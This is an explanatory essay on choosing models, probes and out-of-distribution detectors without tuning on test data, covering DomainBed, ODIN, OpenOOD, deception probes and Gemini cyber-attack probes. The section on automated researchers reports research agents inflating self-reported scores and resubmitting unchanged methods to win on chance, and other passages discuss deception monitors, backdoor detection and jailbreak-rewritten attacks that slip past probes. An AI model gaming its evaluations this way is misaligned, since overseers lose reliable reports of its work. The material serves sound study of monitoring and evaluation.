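The validation regime helped greatly when the clue was strong in training, because the clue was useless in the validation regime and a model that relied on it scored badly there. Zhang and colleagues deliberately placed the validation regime between the training and test regions, and say they expected this result. In practice, developers may not know which correlation will fail, or may have no data in which it has already failed.

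The validation regime did not help on unmodified data. Zhang and colleagues compared the two selection methods for eight training methods on three tasks, the one above and two with chest X-rays. The validation regime gave a lower test score in 19 of the 24 comparisons, though most differences were small compared with the variation between runs. For the intensive-care data, the likely reason is that the South was not an unfamiliar regime, since models trained on the other regions did at least as well there as a model trained on the South itself (0.879 against 0.852). But the X-ray test site, the only one outside the United States, was clearly unfamiliar, and choosing models on a third American site did not help there either.

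A validation regime is most useful when it breaks the same shortcuts as the test regime. Developers can't check this without using the test regime, but they can improve their chances by validating on several regimes. The calculation for the twenty probes shows how much this might help. If the engineers rank the probes by their average accuracy over q independent validation regimes, the winner's expected lead in a new regime is

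cA / √(A + (B + E)/q)

where A, B and E are again the variances of the shared part, the regime-specific part and the noise, and c is 1.87 for twenty probes. With the earlier numbers, the lead is 3.3 points for one validation regime, 4.0 for two and 4.6 for four. It could never exceed 5.6, the lead of the probe with the best shared part. Three datasets that all consist of translated prompts would count for less than three independent regimes.

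A validation regime is easier to find when a shift comes in degrees. In *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022) trained models to predict how a block of material stores energy when stretched. Each block contained a stiff region in the shape of a handwritten digit. The region was up to 100 or 90 times as stiff as its surroundings in the training environments, and up to 75 or 50 times in the two test sets. Yuan and colleagues took their validation data from the training environments. A team could instead tune on the set at 75 and test on the one at 50. A good result would support a claim about smaller differences in stiffness than those used for training and tuning, but not about other kinds of shift.

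### Leaving out one training domain at a time

Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation gives developers several validation regimes without new data, but in DomainBed it did worse than training-domain validation for all nine methods, by 2.1 to 5.2 points on average.

Much of the gap comes from the coloured digits, where there are only two training domains, so each trial model trains on one. When DomainBed uses the domain where colour matches in 90% of the images as the test domain, a trial model trained on the 80% domain will classify by colour and score about 10% on the reversed images, while a model that has learned nothing scores 50%. The procedure then selects hyperparameters that barely train the model. This is probably what happened, since scores of 50%, 50% and 10% would average 37%, close to the 34.2% and 36.3% in the table.

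On the other six datasets, ordinary training lost only 0.8 points. This loss may come from a smaller version of the same problem, since the trial models train on fewer domains than the final model and may therefore have different best hyperparameters. The method is most reasonable when developers have many training domains that plausibly resemble the regimes they will meet later, such as dozens of hospitals. With only three or four domains, the average over held-out domains is a rough estimate, and holding one out changes the training data considerably.

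### Unlabelled data and fixed defaults

Developers sometimes have unlabeled inputs from the setting where they will use a model. They can then choose a model by a measure that needs no labels, such as its average confidence or how often it agrees with another model. *Agreement-on-the-Line*, the 2022 paper described earlier, found that agreement between networks often follows the same pattern as accuracy. Choosing a model this way assumes that confidence or agreement falls when accuracy does.

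The coloured digits show how this can fail. Two networks that classify by colour will give the same answers to nearly all the reversed images, as confidently as before, although about 90% of those answers are wrong. High agreement would give the developers false reassurance. Selecting on unlabelled test inputs also makes the result a claim about adaptation, unless the product will repeat the selection for each new regime.

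Another option is to fix the hyperparameters in advance, using earlier work or a different dataset. This leaks no test information if the values don't come from studies that tuned on the same test regime. It does assume that settings carry over between problems, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the quality of a choice made on an external dataset is limited by how closely the two datasets are related.

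Ordinary training is a sensible default. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used it with a larger network and strong data augmentation, and their average results on four popular datasets were better than any they found in earlier papers. Under the same selection method, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the penalties that several methods add to ordinary training. On their unmodified intensive-care data, a weight near zero worked best.

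The default fails when a strong shortcut reverses. For example, ordinary training scored 0.305 when the false clue reversed. A team that suspects such a reversal has good reason to look for a validation regime that would reveal it.

### What oracle results are good for

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark methods, but they think it can show whether a promising new training method has any good configuration before anyone knows how to tune it. They ask researchers to label oracle results clearly, limit access to the test domain, and never compare these results with baselines tuned without that access. Oracle selection also served a good purpose when researchers openly chose the weight of the VQA-CP regulariser by its test score to expose a flaw in the benchmark.

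An oracle score is only roughly the upper bound that researchers often call it. In DomainBed, oracle selection sometimes did worse than training-domain validation. IRM, for instance, fell from 78.1% to 77.1% on the photographs from four collections. A limited number of queries and noise in the selection sample can both lower an oracle score, and trying more configurations might raise it.

An upper bound for one regime can also be the wrong target for a general model. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on the test region. With the false clue added, it reached an AUROC of 0.963, compared with 0.879 for a model trained without the clue, because it had learned that the clue was usually wrong there. They warn that this model would transfer very poorly. A model that did not use the clue would be better for a new hospital, even though it falls far short of the upper bound.

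### One deception probe or several

The difference between a selected model and an oracle is central to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained probes to detect deception in Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. To make the training data, they gave the model simple factual statements with an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. They wrote 57 pairs of these instructions with the help of a language model. Some pairs described a specific type of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, while others only varied the wording.

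They tested the probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest answers. A probe trained with a standard pair of instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689, and two other ways of choosing a probe did better:

| Choice of probe | Average AUROC | Gain | Data used to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 | | None |
| One probe for all datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 | 50 examples from each of three test datasets |
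| Best probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 | The scores on that dataset |

The gain of 0.032 is a reasonable estimate of what a single, better-chosen probe can add. Natarajan and colleagues did not reuse the 150 examples when they measured the gain, and they used only three of the ten datasets to choose the probe. Those three supplied new test examples from a familiar regime, so an average over the other seven would be cleaner evidence of generalisation. The paper also describes this probe at one point as the best on average across all datasets, and if they chose it that way, the 0.032 is an oracle result too.

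The gain of 0.108 is how much better the probes could do if somebody always knew which one to use. It comes from what Natarajan and colleagues call an oracle analysis, in which they ran all the probes for specific types of deception on each dataset and reported the best result. They mention that, on every dataset, at least one of these probes beat the standard one, but that is weak evidence that particular probes match particular datasets. If the 16 specific probes and the standard one were equally good, the best of the 16 would still win on a given dataset 16 times out of 17, and on all ten datasets about 55% of the time.

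One dataset, which contains lies about known facts told under pressure, contributes nearly a third of the total gain. The standard probe's AUROC on it was 0.374, which is worse than guessing, while the best specific probe reached 0.697. Reversing the standard probe's scores would have given 0.626, but nobody could have known to do that without labels.

In one of two further checks, Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and ranked all the probes on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% expected by chance, so luck with individual examples does not explain most choices. But both halves contained the same kind of deception, so the result supports only an adaptation claim.

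The second check is more relevant to new regimes. The researchers generated artificial examples of 16 types of deception and tested the probe designed for each type on the matching examples. The type determined the probe in advance, so no probe was chosen by its score. The matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types and ranked in the top three for eight, compared with about three expected by chance. This is fair evidence that knowing the type of deception helps. The paper also suggests that the full gain of 0.108 is achievable by choosing probes in advance, but these artificial examples can't establish that. A stronger test would assign a type to each of the ten datasets before scoring any probes on it.

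A company with labelled examples of the deception it fears would do better to train a probe on them. Probes trained directly on each of the ten datasets had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of them. The oracle figure is mainly useful for deciding whether to build several specialised probes, and is little guide to how well a company would choose among them.

### Automated researchers

AI agents can now propose a method, train a model and read its score on their own. They can try far more candidates than a human team, so controlling what they select on is more important. With the spreads used for the twenty probes, the best of 150 independent candidates would lead by 13.7 points on the regime used for selection and 4.6 points elsewhere, compared with 9.6 and 3.3 for the best of twenty.

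Agents also use earlier scores to choose what to try next. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents and found that a simple one, which greedily followed whatever improved its score, nearly matched the best. Repeated queries like these can lead to adaptive overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why an agent's validation score nevertheless tends to stay close to its true performance. Its training and validation data come from the same distribution, so the explanation would cover selection optimism but not regime-specific gains.

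*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) compared picking an agent's final submission by validation score with picking it by test score on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions for agents. Picking by test score raised the share of competitions in which the agents won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points, according to *AIRA_2* (2026). The agents had therefore often produced a better submission than the one they chose. Some of the difference is luck, because the test scores decided both which submission to pick and whether it earned a medal.

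*AIRA_2* attributes the gap to two causes. Agents may inflate scores that they calculate and report themselves, and they use the same validation data to guide the search and to pick the final submission. Developers can address the first by having a separate program calculate the scores, and the second by reserving separate data for the final choice.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner took both precautions in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had agents look for training methods that reduce unwanted behaviours, such as deception or giving in to jailbreaks, in small language models. For each of ten behaviours, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to raise scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test examples. They submitted trained models to a separate evaluator, and another language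 model checked their code for benchmark data before each run.

Chen and colleagues hid one more benchmark for each behaviour from the agents. The agents' instructions never mentioned it, and the operating system blocked access to its data. For all ten behaviours, the method that ranked first on the agents' own benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. Nobody had yet used the hidden benchmarks to choose a method, so this is sound evidence that the methods generalise beyond the data the agents optimised on.

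Chen and colleagues next used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the ones they chose with Petri, a tool in which one language model generates scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. They state that this made the hidden benchmark a validation set and Petri the test. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every behaviour and conversation length.

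The hidden benchmarks differed in how unfamiliar they were. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark consisted of more games from a collection the agents had already optimised on. For prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), it used a new setting in which the model has tools. Chen and colleagues also required every hidden benchmark to involve the same underlying cause as the visible ones. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for example, would count as having different causes. The results therefore support claims about new scenarios, but not about new causes of bad behaviour.

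When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This fits the calculation for several validation regimes, since a method that suits only one of four benchmarks will rarely have the best overall score. Chen and colleagues strengthened this effect by using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark shows no improvement.

The best automated method beat the best human proposal for all seven behaviours the humans worked on. But it was the best of about 150 scored methods, which the paper says makes its score "biased upwards", and the 28 human researchers had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results.

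Some agents exploited the noise deliberately. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Any gain from this is entirely selection optimism. Only one flagged method reached the top three because of the cheating, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. No flagged method became the reported method. DomainBed's limit of one query per configuration would prevent such repeats if the evaluator could detect methods it had already scored.

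In a last experiment, an agent created training data for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. This time Petri guided the search. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65%, and the released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The 65% is a validation score, so the real gap between the two models may be wider than seven points. The researchers would need an audit that wasn't used to choose the best attempt to measure that gap.

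## Tuning detectors of unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a program that flags inputs unlike a model's training data, so that the model can withhold a prediction or pass the case to a person. Researchers often call such inputs outliers. A model for diagnosing pneumonia might receive an X-ray of a knee, and without a detector it would still output a probability of pneumonia.

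Developers can choose the settings of an ordinary classifier on data held out from training. An OOD detector is harder to tune, because its developers have plenty of familiar inputs but no sample of the outliers that will appear in use. They usually pick some outliers themselves and keep the settings that best separate these from the familiar inputs. The first premise of the argument for the rule is that the claim concerns regimes the developers do not know. This is nearly always true of OOD detectors, because developers who knew what the outliers would look like could train an ordinary classifier to recognise them.

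### How ODIN works

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, a popular detector that works with an existing image classifier. The classifier gives an image a raw score for each class and converts these scores into probabilities. ODIN builds on a simpler baseline that treats the largest probability as a measure of how familiar the image is, and flags the image if that probability is below a threshold.

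ODIN first divides the raw scores by a number T, called the temperature. If fᵢ(x) is the raw score of image x for class i, the familiarity score is

S(x; T) = maxᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T)

Changing the temperature can change which of two images looks more familiar. Suppose a classifier for dogs, cats and trucks gives a picture of a dog the raw scores 10, 7 and −5, and an outlier 10, 5 and 5. At a temperature of 1, the top class's probability is 0.95 for the dog and 0.99 for the outlier, so no threshold could flag the outlier without also flagging the dog. At a temperature of 10, it is 0.51 for the dog and 0.45 for the outlier. A high temperature gives more weight to the average gap between the top class and the rest, which tends to be wider for familiar images.

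Next, ODIN changes every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the familiarity score:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

This usually raises the scores of familiar images more than those of outliers. ODIN then compares the altered image's score with the threshold.

Developers using ODIN therefore have to choose a temperature, a perturbation size ε and a threshold. Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each outlier dataset and used them to compare 10 temperatures and 21 perturbation sizes. They kept the combination that caught the most outliers when the threshold let 95% of familiar images through, and tested it on the remaining images from the same dataset. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN caught 95.7% of outliers cropped from TinyImageNet (small pictures from 200 ImageNet classes), while the baseline caught 65.3%.

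Outliers are the target cases here, so these figures are TPRs at an FPR of 5%. Many papers on OOD detection instead treat familiar inputs as the target cases and report the share of outliers missed as the "FPR at 95% TPR".

Tuning on one part of an outlier dataset and testing on another supports only an adaptation claim, as with the long documents split in two. The practice was common in early work. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detection, lists four earlier papers that chose hyperparameters on test samples. One introduced ODIN. Another was a 2018 paper by Lee and colleagues, whose detector measures how far an image's internal features are from the average for each class. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) reports that Lee and colleagues also proposed tuning on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier.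 The 2019 paper used only the version tuned this way in its comparisons, because it gives more realistic estimates.

### Tuning on the wrong outliers

Liang and colleagues say the choice of tuning outliers seems unimportant. To check, they tuned ODIN on each of seven outlier datasets, five of real photographs and two of random noise, and tested every version on all seven. The table gives the percentage of outliers caught for the five photograph datasets, with a network trained on CIFAR-10. Two of these, LSUN and iSUN, are collections of scenes.

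| Test outliers | Baseline | ODIN tuned on cropped LSUN | ODIN tuned on any of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 65.3% | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 59.3% | 85.1% | 92.5% |
| LSUN, cropped | 60.7% | 91.9% | 86.2% |
| LSUN, resized | 66.4% | 89.6% | 95.2% |
| iSUN | 62.8% | 87.4% | 93.7% |

The choice of tuning outliers affected ODIN's results. Six tuning datasets gave identical results because they led to the same settings. Tuning on cropped LSUN instead set the perturbation size to zero and nearly doubled the share of resized TinyImageNet outliers that ODIN missed, from 7.5% to 14.9%. Even with this worse choice, ODIN kept most of its lead over the baseline.

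Later work found ODIN more sensitive to perturbation size. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) tested it on a network trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, using pictures of house numbers (SVHN) as outliers. The best perturbation size for a network trained on all the data did very poorly for one trained on little data, and vice versa. A badly chosen size can make ODIN worse than the baseline.

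In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) tuned ODIN's perturbation without any outliers. They fixed the temperature at 1,000 and chose the perturbation size that most raised the average familiarity score of held-out familiar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, this version caught 51.9% of resized TinyImageNet outliers, compared with 47.4% for the baseline and 92.4% for ODIN tuned on the test outliers. At face value, almost all of ODIN's improvement over the baseline depended on access to the test outliers.

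However, Hsu and colleagues took the 92.4% from another paper, which had trained its own network. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the order reversed: the version tuned without outliers caught 59.4% of them, and the version tuned on the test outliers caught 42.6%. Tuning on the test outliers should not make a detector that much worse at catching them, so the two versions must have differed in some other way, such as the networks or the range of perturbations searched.

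Hsu and colleagues also designed a detector that depends less on tuning. Their classifier divides its class scores by a learned quantity meant to reflect how familiar the image is. Without using any outliers, this detector caught more outliers than the tuned versions of both ODIN and Lee and colleagues' detector in five of six comparisons. *OpenOOD v1.5* lists *Generalized ODIN* among the papers that tuned on test samples, but this is accurate only for the familiar images. Hsu and colleagues chose the size of the perturbation using the same familiar images on which they measured performance. This probably made little difference, because they chose from only six sizes.

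### Testing on a third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a procedure called OD-test, which tunes a detector on one set of outliers and tests it on another:

1. Choose a source dataset, which supplies the familiar images, and train the method on its training part. The result is a family of possible rules for rejecting images. For the baseline, the family contains one rule for every possible threshold.
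2. Choose one outlier dataset, and pick the rule that best separates it from held-out source images.
3. Test that rule on new source images and a third dataset, which played no part in the first two steps.
4. Repeat with every compatible combination of datasets and average the accuracy.

Familiar images and outliers count equally, so guessing scores 50%. Shafaei and colleagues used seven image datasets and two kinds of random noise, which gave 308 combinations of three. For comparison, they evaluated many of the methods on all 46 pairs in the usual way, with the same outlier dataset for tuning and testing.

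The difference was largest for a neural network trained directly to separate source images from the tuning outliers. It was nearly perfect on new images from the same two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from a third dataset. When it accepted nearly all the source images, it detected only about 36% of those outliers.

Methods with more freedom to fit the tuning outliers generally lost more accuracy. This agrees with the earlier calculation for the twenty probes, where trying more candidates increased the gain specific to one regime. A network with millions of adjustable parameters can learn far more quirks of one outlier dataset than a detector with a single threshold can.

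ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy was below 80%. A simple detector that measured the distance to the nearest training image did better on average than both the baseline and an ensemble of five networks, whether the test used two datasets or three.

OD-test measures accuracy at a threshold chosen on the tuning outliers. A detector can therefore lose accuracy on new outliers because it no longer ranks them below familiar images, or because the threshold is wrong for them. The average accuracy does not separate these causes, and a better threshold would fix only the second.

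The 308 results also come from only nine collections of images, so they provide much less evidence than 308 independent results would. Because every outlier collection serves as test data in turn, a researcher who keeps adjusting a detector until its OD-test average rises is tuning on all of them.

### Validation outliers in OpenOOD

OpenOOD v1.5 assigns fixed roles to its datasets so that researchers can compare detectors tuned on the same outliers. Zhang and colleagues require that the validation outliers, and any outliers used in training, share no classes with the test outliers. They say detection became an ordinary classification problem in the first version of OpenOOD because the training and test outliers shared some classes.

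| Familiar data | Validation outliers | Test outliers from the same source | Other test outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 TinyImageNet pictures from 20 classes | Other TinyImageNet classes | CIFAR-100, handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, places |
| CIFAR-100 | The same 1,000 pictures | Other TinyImageNet classes | CIFAR-10, handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, places |
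| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes or 200 of them | Held-out pictures from OpenImage-O, a collection of varied photographs | The rest of OpenImage-O | SSB-hard and NINCO (two sets of difficult pictures), plants, textures |

This is a clear improvement on tuning separately for each test dataset, because a detector tuned on TinyImageNet has to use the same settings for digits and textures. But one test dataset in each benchmark still comes from the same source as the validation outliers, and it can substantially affect the headline scores.

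OpenOOD reports separate averages for near outliers, which are similar to the familiar data or hard to tell from them, and far outliers, which are easier to distinguish. TinyImageNet is one of two near datasets in the CIFAR benchmarks, and OpenImage-O is one of three far datasets in the ImageNet benchmarks. Half of the CIFAR near average and a third of the ImageNet far average may therefore benefit from tuning on the same source. Readers who want evidence about unfamiliar sources can leave those two datasets out and average the rest.

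### Simulated outliers

*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tuned several recent detectors on different outlier datasets from OpenOOD and found that the choice of dataset could change their ranking. A benchmark with a single set of validation outliers cannot show this because it produces only one ranking.

Mondal and colleagues propose making outliers from the training data. They train a new classifier without some randomly chosen classes and treat images from those classes as its outliers. They repeat this with different classes left out and look for the detector settings that work best on average. They also vary how many classes they leave out, and choose the number whose settings perform best on freshly drawn samples of the simulated data. They then apply those settings to the original classifier, trained on every class.

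The idea is similar to leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, with classes in place of domains. It keeps the test outliers out of tuning but takes a lot of compute. Mondal and colleagues trained 50 extra networks for CIFAR-10 and 30 for ImageNet with all its classes, and they acknowledge that the compute required could be a problem for large language models.

They compared left-out classes with two cheaper kinds of artificial outlier, images of pure Gaussian noise and adversarial images. Their five detectors use a network's internal activations:

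- KNN measures the distance to an image's k-th nearest neighbour in the training data.
- ReAct limits unusually large activations.
- ASH removes small activations.
- VRA and PLF reshape the activations in more flexible ways.

The table gives AUROCs for a CIFAR-10 network with CIFAR-100 as the test outliers. The last column shows how often left-out classes gave the best result across all 27 combinations of classifier and test outliers.

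| Detector | Settings to tune | Gaussian noise | Adversarial images | Left-out classes | Left-out classes best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 1 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 15 of 27 |
| ReAct | 1 | 0.858 | 0.855 | 0.864 | 13 of 27 |
| ASH | 1 | 0.742 | 0.770 | 0.768 | 4 of 27 |
| VRA | 3 | 0.718 | 0.857 | 0.862 | 17 of 27 |
| PLF | 7 | 0.825 | 0.847 | 0.856 | 22 of 27 |

VRA was the worst of the five detectors when tuned on Gaussian noise and the second best when tuned on adversarial images. Its score after tuning on Gaussian noise also varied widely between runs, so a researcher who tuned it that way could easily have dismissed a good detector.

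Left-out classes helped most with PLF and VRA, the two detectors with several settings. Mondal and colleagues suggest that such detectors can overfit to artificial noise, which is consistent with the OD-test results. For ASH, however, adversarial images gave the best result in 16 of the 27 combinations. They also claim that PLF did best with left-out classes on all five test datasets for ResNet-50, one of their ImageNet networks, but their figures show this for only three.

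Some evidence suggests that test results did not guide the tuning. On the 200-class version of ImageNet, Mondal and colleagues tried leaving out 10, 20, 30 or 40 classes. For KNN, ASH and PLF, the number their procedure chose gave the lowest average test score of the four, or tied for the lowest. They would probably not have chosen it if they had been looking at those scores.

They also compared their method with tuning on OpenOOD's real validation outliers, and describe the results as generally comparable. On both versions of ImageNet, tuning on left-out classes gave lower AUROC on far outliers for all five detectors, by 0.003 to 0.034. On near outliers, it gave slightly higher AUROC in eight of the ten comparisons.

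The largest loss was for PLF on the full ImageNet, where the AUROC for far outliers fell from 0.953 to 0.919. PLF therefore ranked an outlier and a familiar image in the wrong order about 8% of the time instead of 5%. Part of the difference may arise because the real validation outliers came from OpenImage-O, which is also in the far group. But left-out classes come from the same collection as the familiar images, so they should also prepare a detector better for near outliers than for far ones.

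Developers can also simulate outliers without training more classifiers. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) create them by masking some of the raw class scores that a network gives to familiar images, then use them to tune their detector. This takes much less computation, but it assumes that real outliers affect the scores in a similar way.

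### Whether new classes make a new regime

OpenOOD uses different classes for its validation and test outliers. This may not be enough if a detector's settings depend heavily on image properties other than class, such as style or how the images were collected and resized.

Hsu and colleagues separated two of these effects using DomainNet, which has pictures of 345 classes, each in several styles. They trained a classifier on photographs of 173 of the classes, then used as outliers pictures with new classes, a new style or both. The table gives the AUROC of three detectors, none tuned on outliers.

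| Outliers | Classes | Baseline | ODIN | Hsu and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | new | 0.751 | 0.699 | 0.698 |
| Sketches | familiar | 0.755 | 0.807 | 0.845 |
| Sketches | new | 0.818 | 0.857 | 0.891 |
| Quick drawings | familiar | 0.788 | 0.964 | 0.969 |
| Quick drawings | new | 0.805 | 0.969 | 0.974 |

The two sets of sketches have no classes in common, and neither do the two sets of quick drawings. Yet the three detectors rank in the same order on all four sets, and each detector's scores on the two sets of quick drawings are almost equal. On photographs of new classes, the order changes and the baseline performs best. A researcher who chose a detector on one set of sketches and tested it on the other would confirm the choice, but would learn little about how well it detects new classes in photographs.

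ODIN's best settings also depended on where the outliers came from, not only on whether their classes were new. In one experiment, Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes and used the other 20 as outliers. The best settings for these 20 classes were a temperature of 1 and a perturbation size of 0.0002. For the five datasets of photographs from other sources, the best temperature was 1,000 and the best perturbation was at least ten times as large.

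This is a reason to be cautious about tuning on left-out classes, at least for ODIN. But even with the best settings, ODIN caught only 18.9% of the left-out classes, compared with 15.9% for the baseline. With so little to gain from tuning, chance may have strongly influenced which settings came out best.

When the outliers used for tuning and testing come from different classes, a detector cannot succeed just by recognising the classes it was tuned on, but it can still benefit from whatever else the two sets of pictures share. To support a claim about unfamiliar outliers in general, developers should tune on several kinds of outlier and test on a kind that differs in source and style as well as class.

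Separating the outliers by class is enough to support a narrower claim. A wildlife project that expects new species to appear at its existing cameras could tune a detector on some species left out of training and test it on others. Both sets could come from the same cameras and landscapes, because the project would use the detector there.

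## Setting decision thresholds before the shifted test

A deployed detector compares each score with a threshold that its developers chose before the input arrived. A test on shifted data should also use a threshold chosen in advance. AUROC alone does not show how the detector performs at that threshold, and resetting the threshold on the shifted data uses information that would not be available in deployment.

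### Why AUROC can miss a failed threshold

In the invented table of nine requests, long documents pushed every score below the threshold but left the AUROC unchanged. Scores can also rise under a shift, which causes a different failure.

Suppose the probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.326 gives an FPR of 1%. This threshold is 0.674 below the harmful mean, so the TPR is 75%. The AUROC is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. The difference between their scores has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of √2, so the AUROC is Φ(3/√2) = 0.983, where Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x.

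The table shows what happens when a shift moves the scores. The last two columns give the rates after the engineers reset the threshold on the shifted test data to get an FPR of 1%.

| Change in scores | AUROC | FPR at 2.326 | TPR at 2.326 | FPR after reset | TPR after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% | 1.0% | 75% |
| All rise by 1 | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% | 1.0% | 75% |
| All fall by 1 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% | 1.0% | 75% |
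| Only harmless scores rise by 1 | 0.921 | 9.2% | 75% | 1.0% | 37% |

If one request in a thousand is harmful, 100,000 requests include 100 harmful ones. On familiar data, the detector catches 75 of them and raises about 1,000 false alarms. When all scores rise by 1, it catches 95 but raises about 9,200 false alarms, which its operators would soon notice. When all scores fall by 1, it catches 37 and raises about 40 false alarms, and the operators might take the small number of alarms as good news.

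The AUROC is the same in the first three rows because adding a constant to every score does not change their order. Resetting the threshold restores 1% and 75% in both shifted cases, which hides both failures.

*SpecGuard* (2026) detects backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a language model's behaviour, by monitoring an acceptance rate that falls sharply when a trigger is present. On clean inputs, the average rate is about 0.83 for school mathematics problems but 0.68 for news articles to be summarised. A threshold chosen on mathematics problems and set between those values would flag many harmless articles. The acceptance rate still helps distinguish triggered from clean inputs on the articles, where the signal is weakest, with an AUROC of 0.874.

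### Cut-offs chosen on the test patients

Medical researchers face the same choice when a diagnostic test gives a number and they need a cut-off between "ill" and "healthy". Researchers in Dresden, for example, picked the cut-off that worked best on their own test patients. The test's apparent performance at a cut-off chosen this way is partly due to chance.

The effect of luck depends on the number of patients. Take a test whose results are normally distributed, with averages for ill and healthy patients two standard deviations apart. The best cut-off is halfway between the averages. There the sensitivity (the medical name for the TPR) and the specificity (one minus the FPR) are both 84%. Now suppose the researchers do not know this and pick the cut-off from a sample that is half ill and half healthy. An approximation that treats the sampling noise around the best cut-off as a random walk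 gives these averages for sensitivity and specificity:

| Patients in the study | Reported | On new patients from the same hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 89% | 82% |
| 200 | 86% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 84% |

For the cut-off the researchers chose, the reported figures are about seven points too high with 40 patients, but the error is less than one point with 1,000.

Choosing a new cut-off at a second hospital hides the effect of a shift between hospitals, however many patients the study includes. If the second hospital's equipment raises all results by half a standard deviation, specificity at the original cut-off falls from 84% to 69%, while sensitivity rises to 93%. Researchers who choose a new cut-off there will report about 84% for both, but anyone who used the test there with its original cut-off would get 69% and 93%.

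### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In Google DeepMind's January 2026 study of probes for cyber-attack requests, Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds on data unlike most of the test data. They say they did this to avoid optimising the thresholds on the test distribution. No prompt appears in more than one of the three parts of the data.

| Data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
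| Ordinary short requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Short harmless requests about security | yes | no | yes |
| Harmless conversations about security | yes | no | yes |
| Long harmless documents | no | no | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | yes | no | yes |
| Attacks in long documents | no | no | yes |
| Attacks rewritten with known jailbreaks | no | no | yes |
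| Attacks that a language model rewrote as stories | no | no | yes |

The ordinary requests in the training set came from one Google product, and those in the validation and test sets came from another. None of the ordinary validation requests involved coding, while all of the ordinary test requests did. The long documents contained whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The team also removed 1,711 of its 2,147 long attacks because the underlying request matched one in the short training data.

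To choose a threshold, they minimised a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. Since the validation data held only ordinary requests and short attacks, the threshold minimised

(50 × FPR + 5 × FNR) / 55

where FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of attacks missed. One extra point of FPR therefore cost as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. The heavy weight on ordinary traffic reflects how rare real attacks are.

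The table gives error rates for some of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that read each request and classified it directly.

| Detector | Ordinary short requests flagged | Long harmless documents flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reading | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
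| Attention-weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Sum of 20 highest readings | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% | 7.61% | 38.52% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Probe found by automated search | 0.1% | 1.72% | 4.76% | 11.28% | 27.61% |
| Attention-weighted average, also trained on long documents | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% | 3.33% | 35.50% |
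| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 8.74% | 20.65% |

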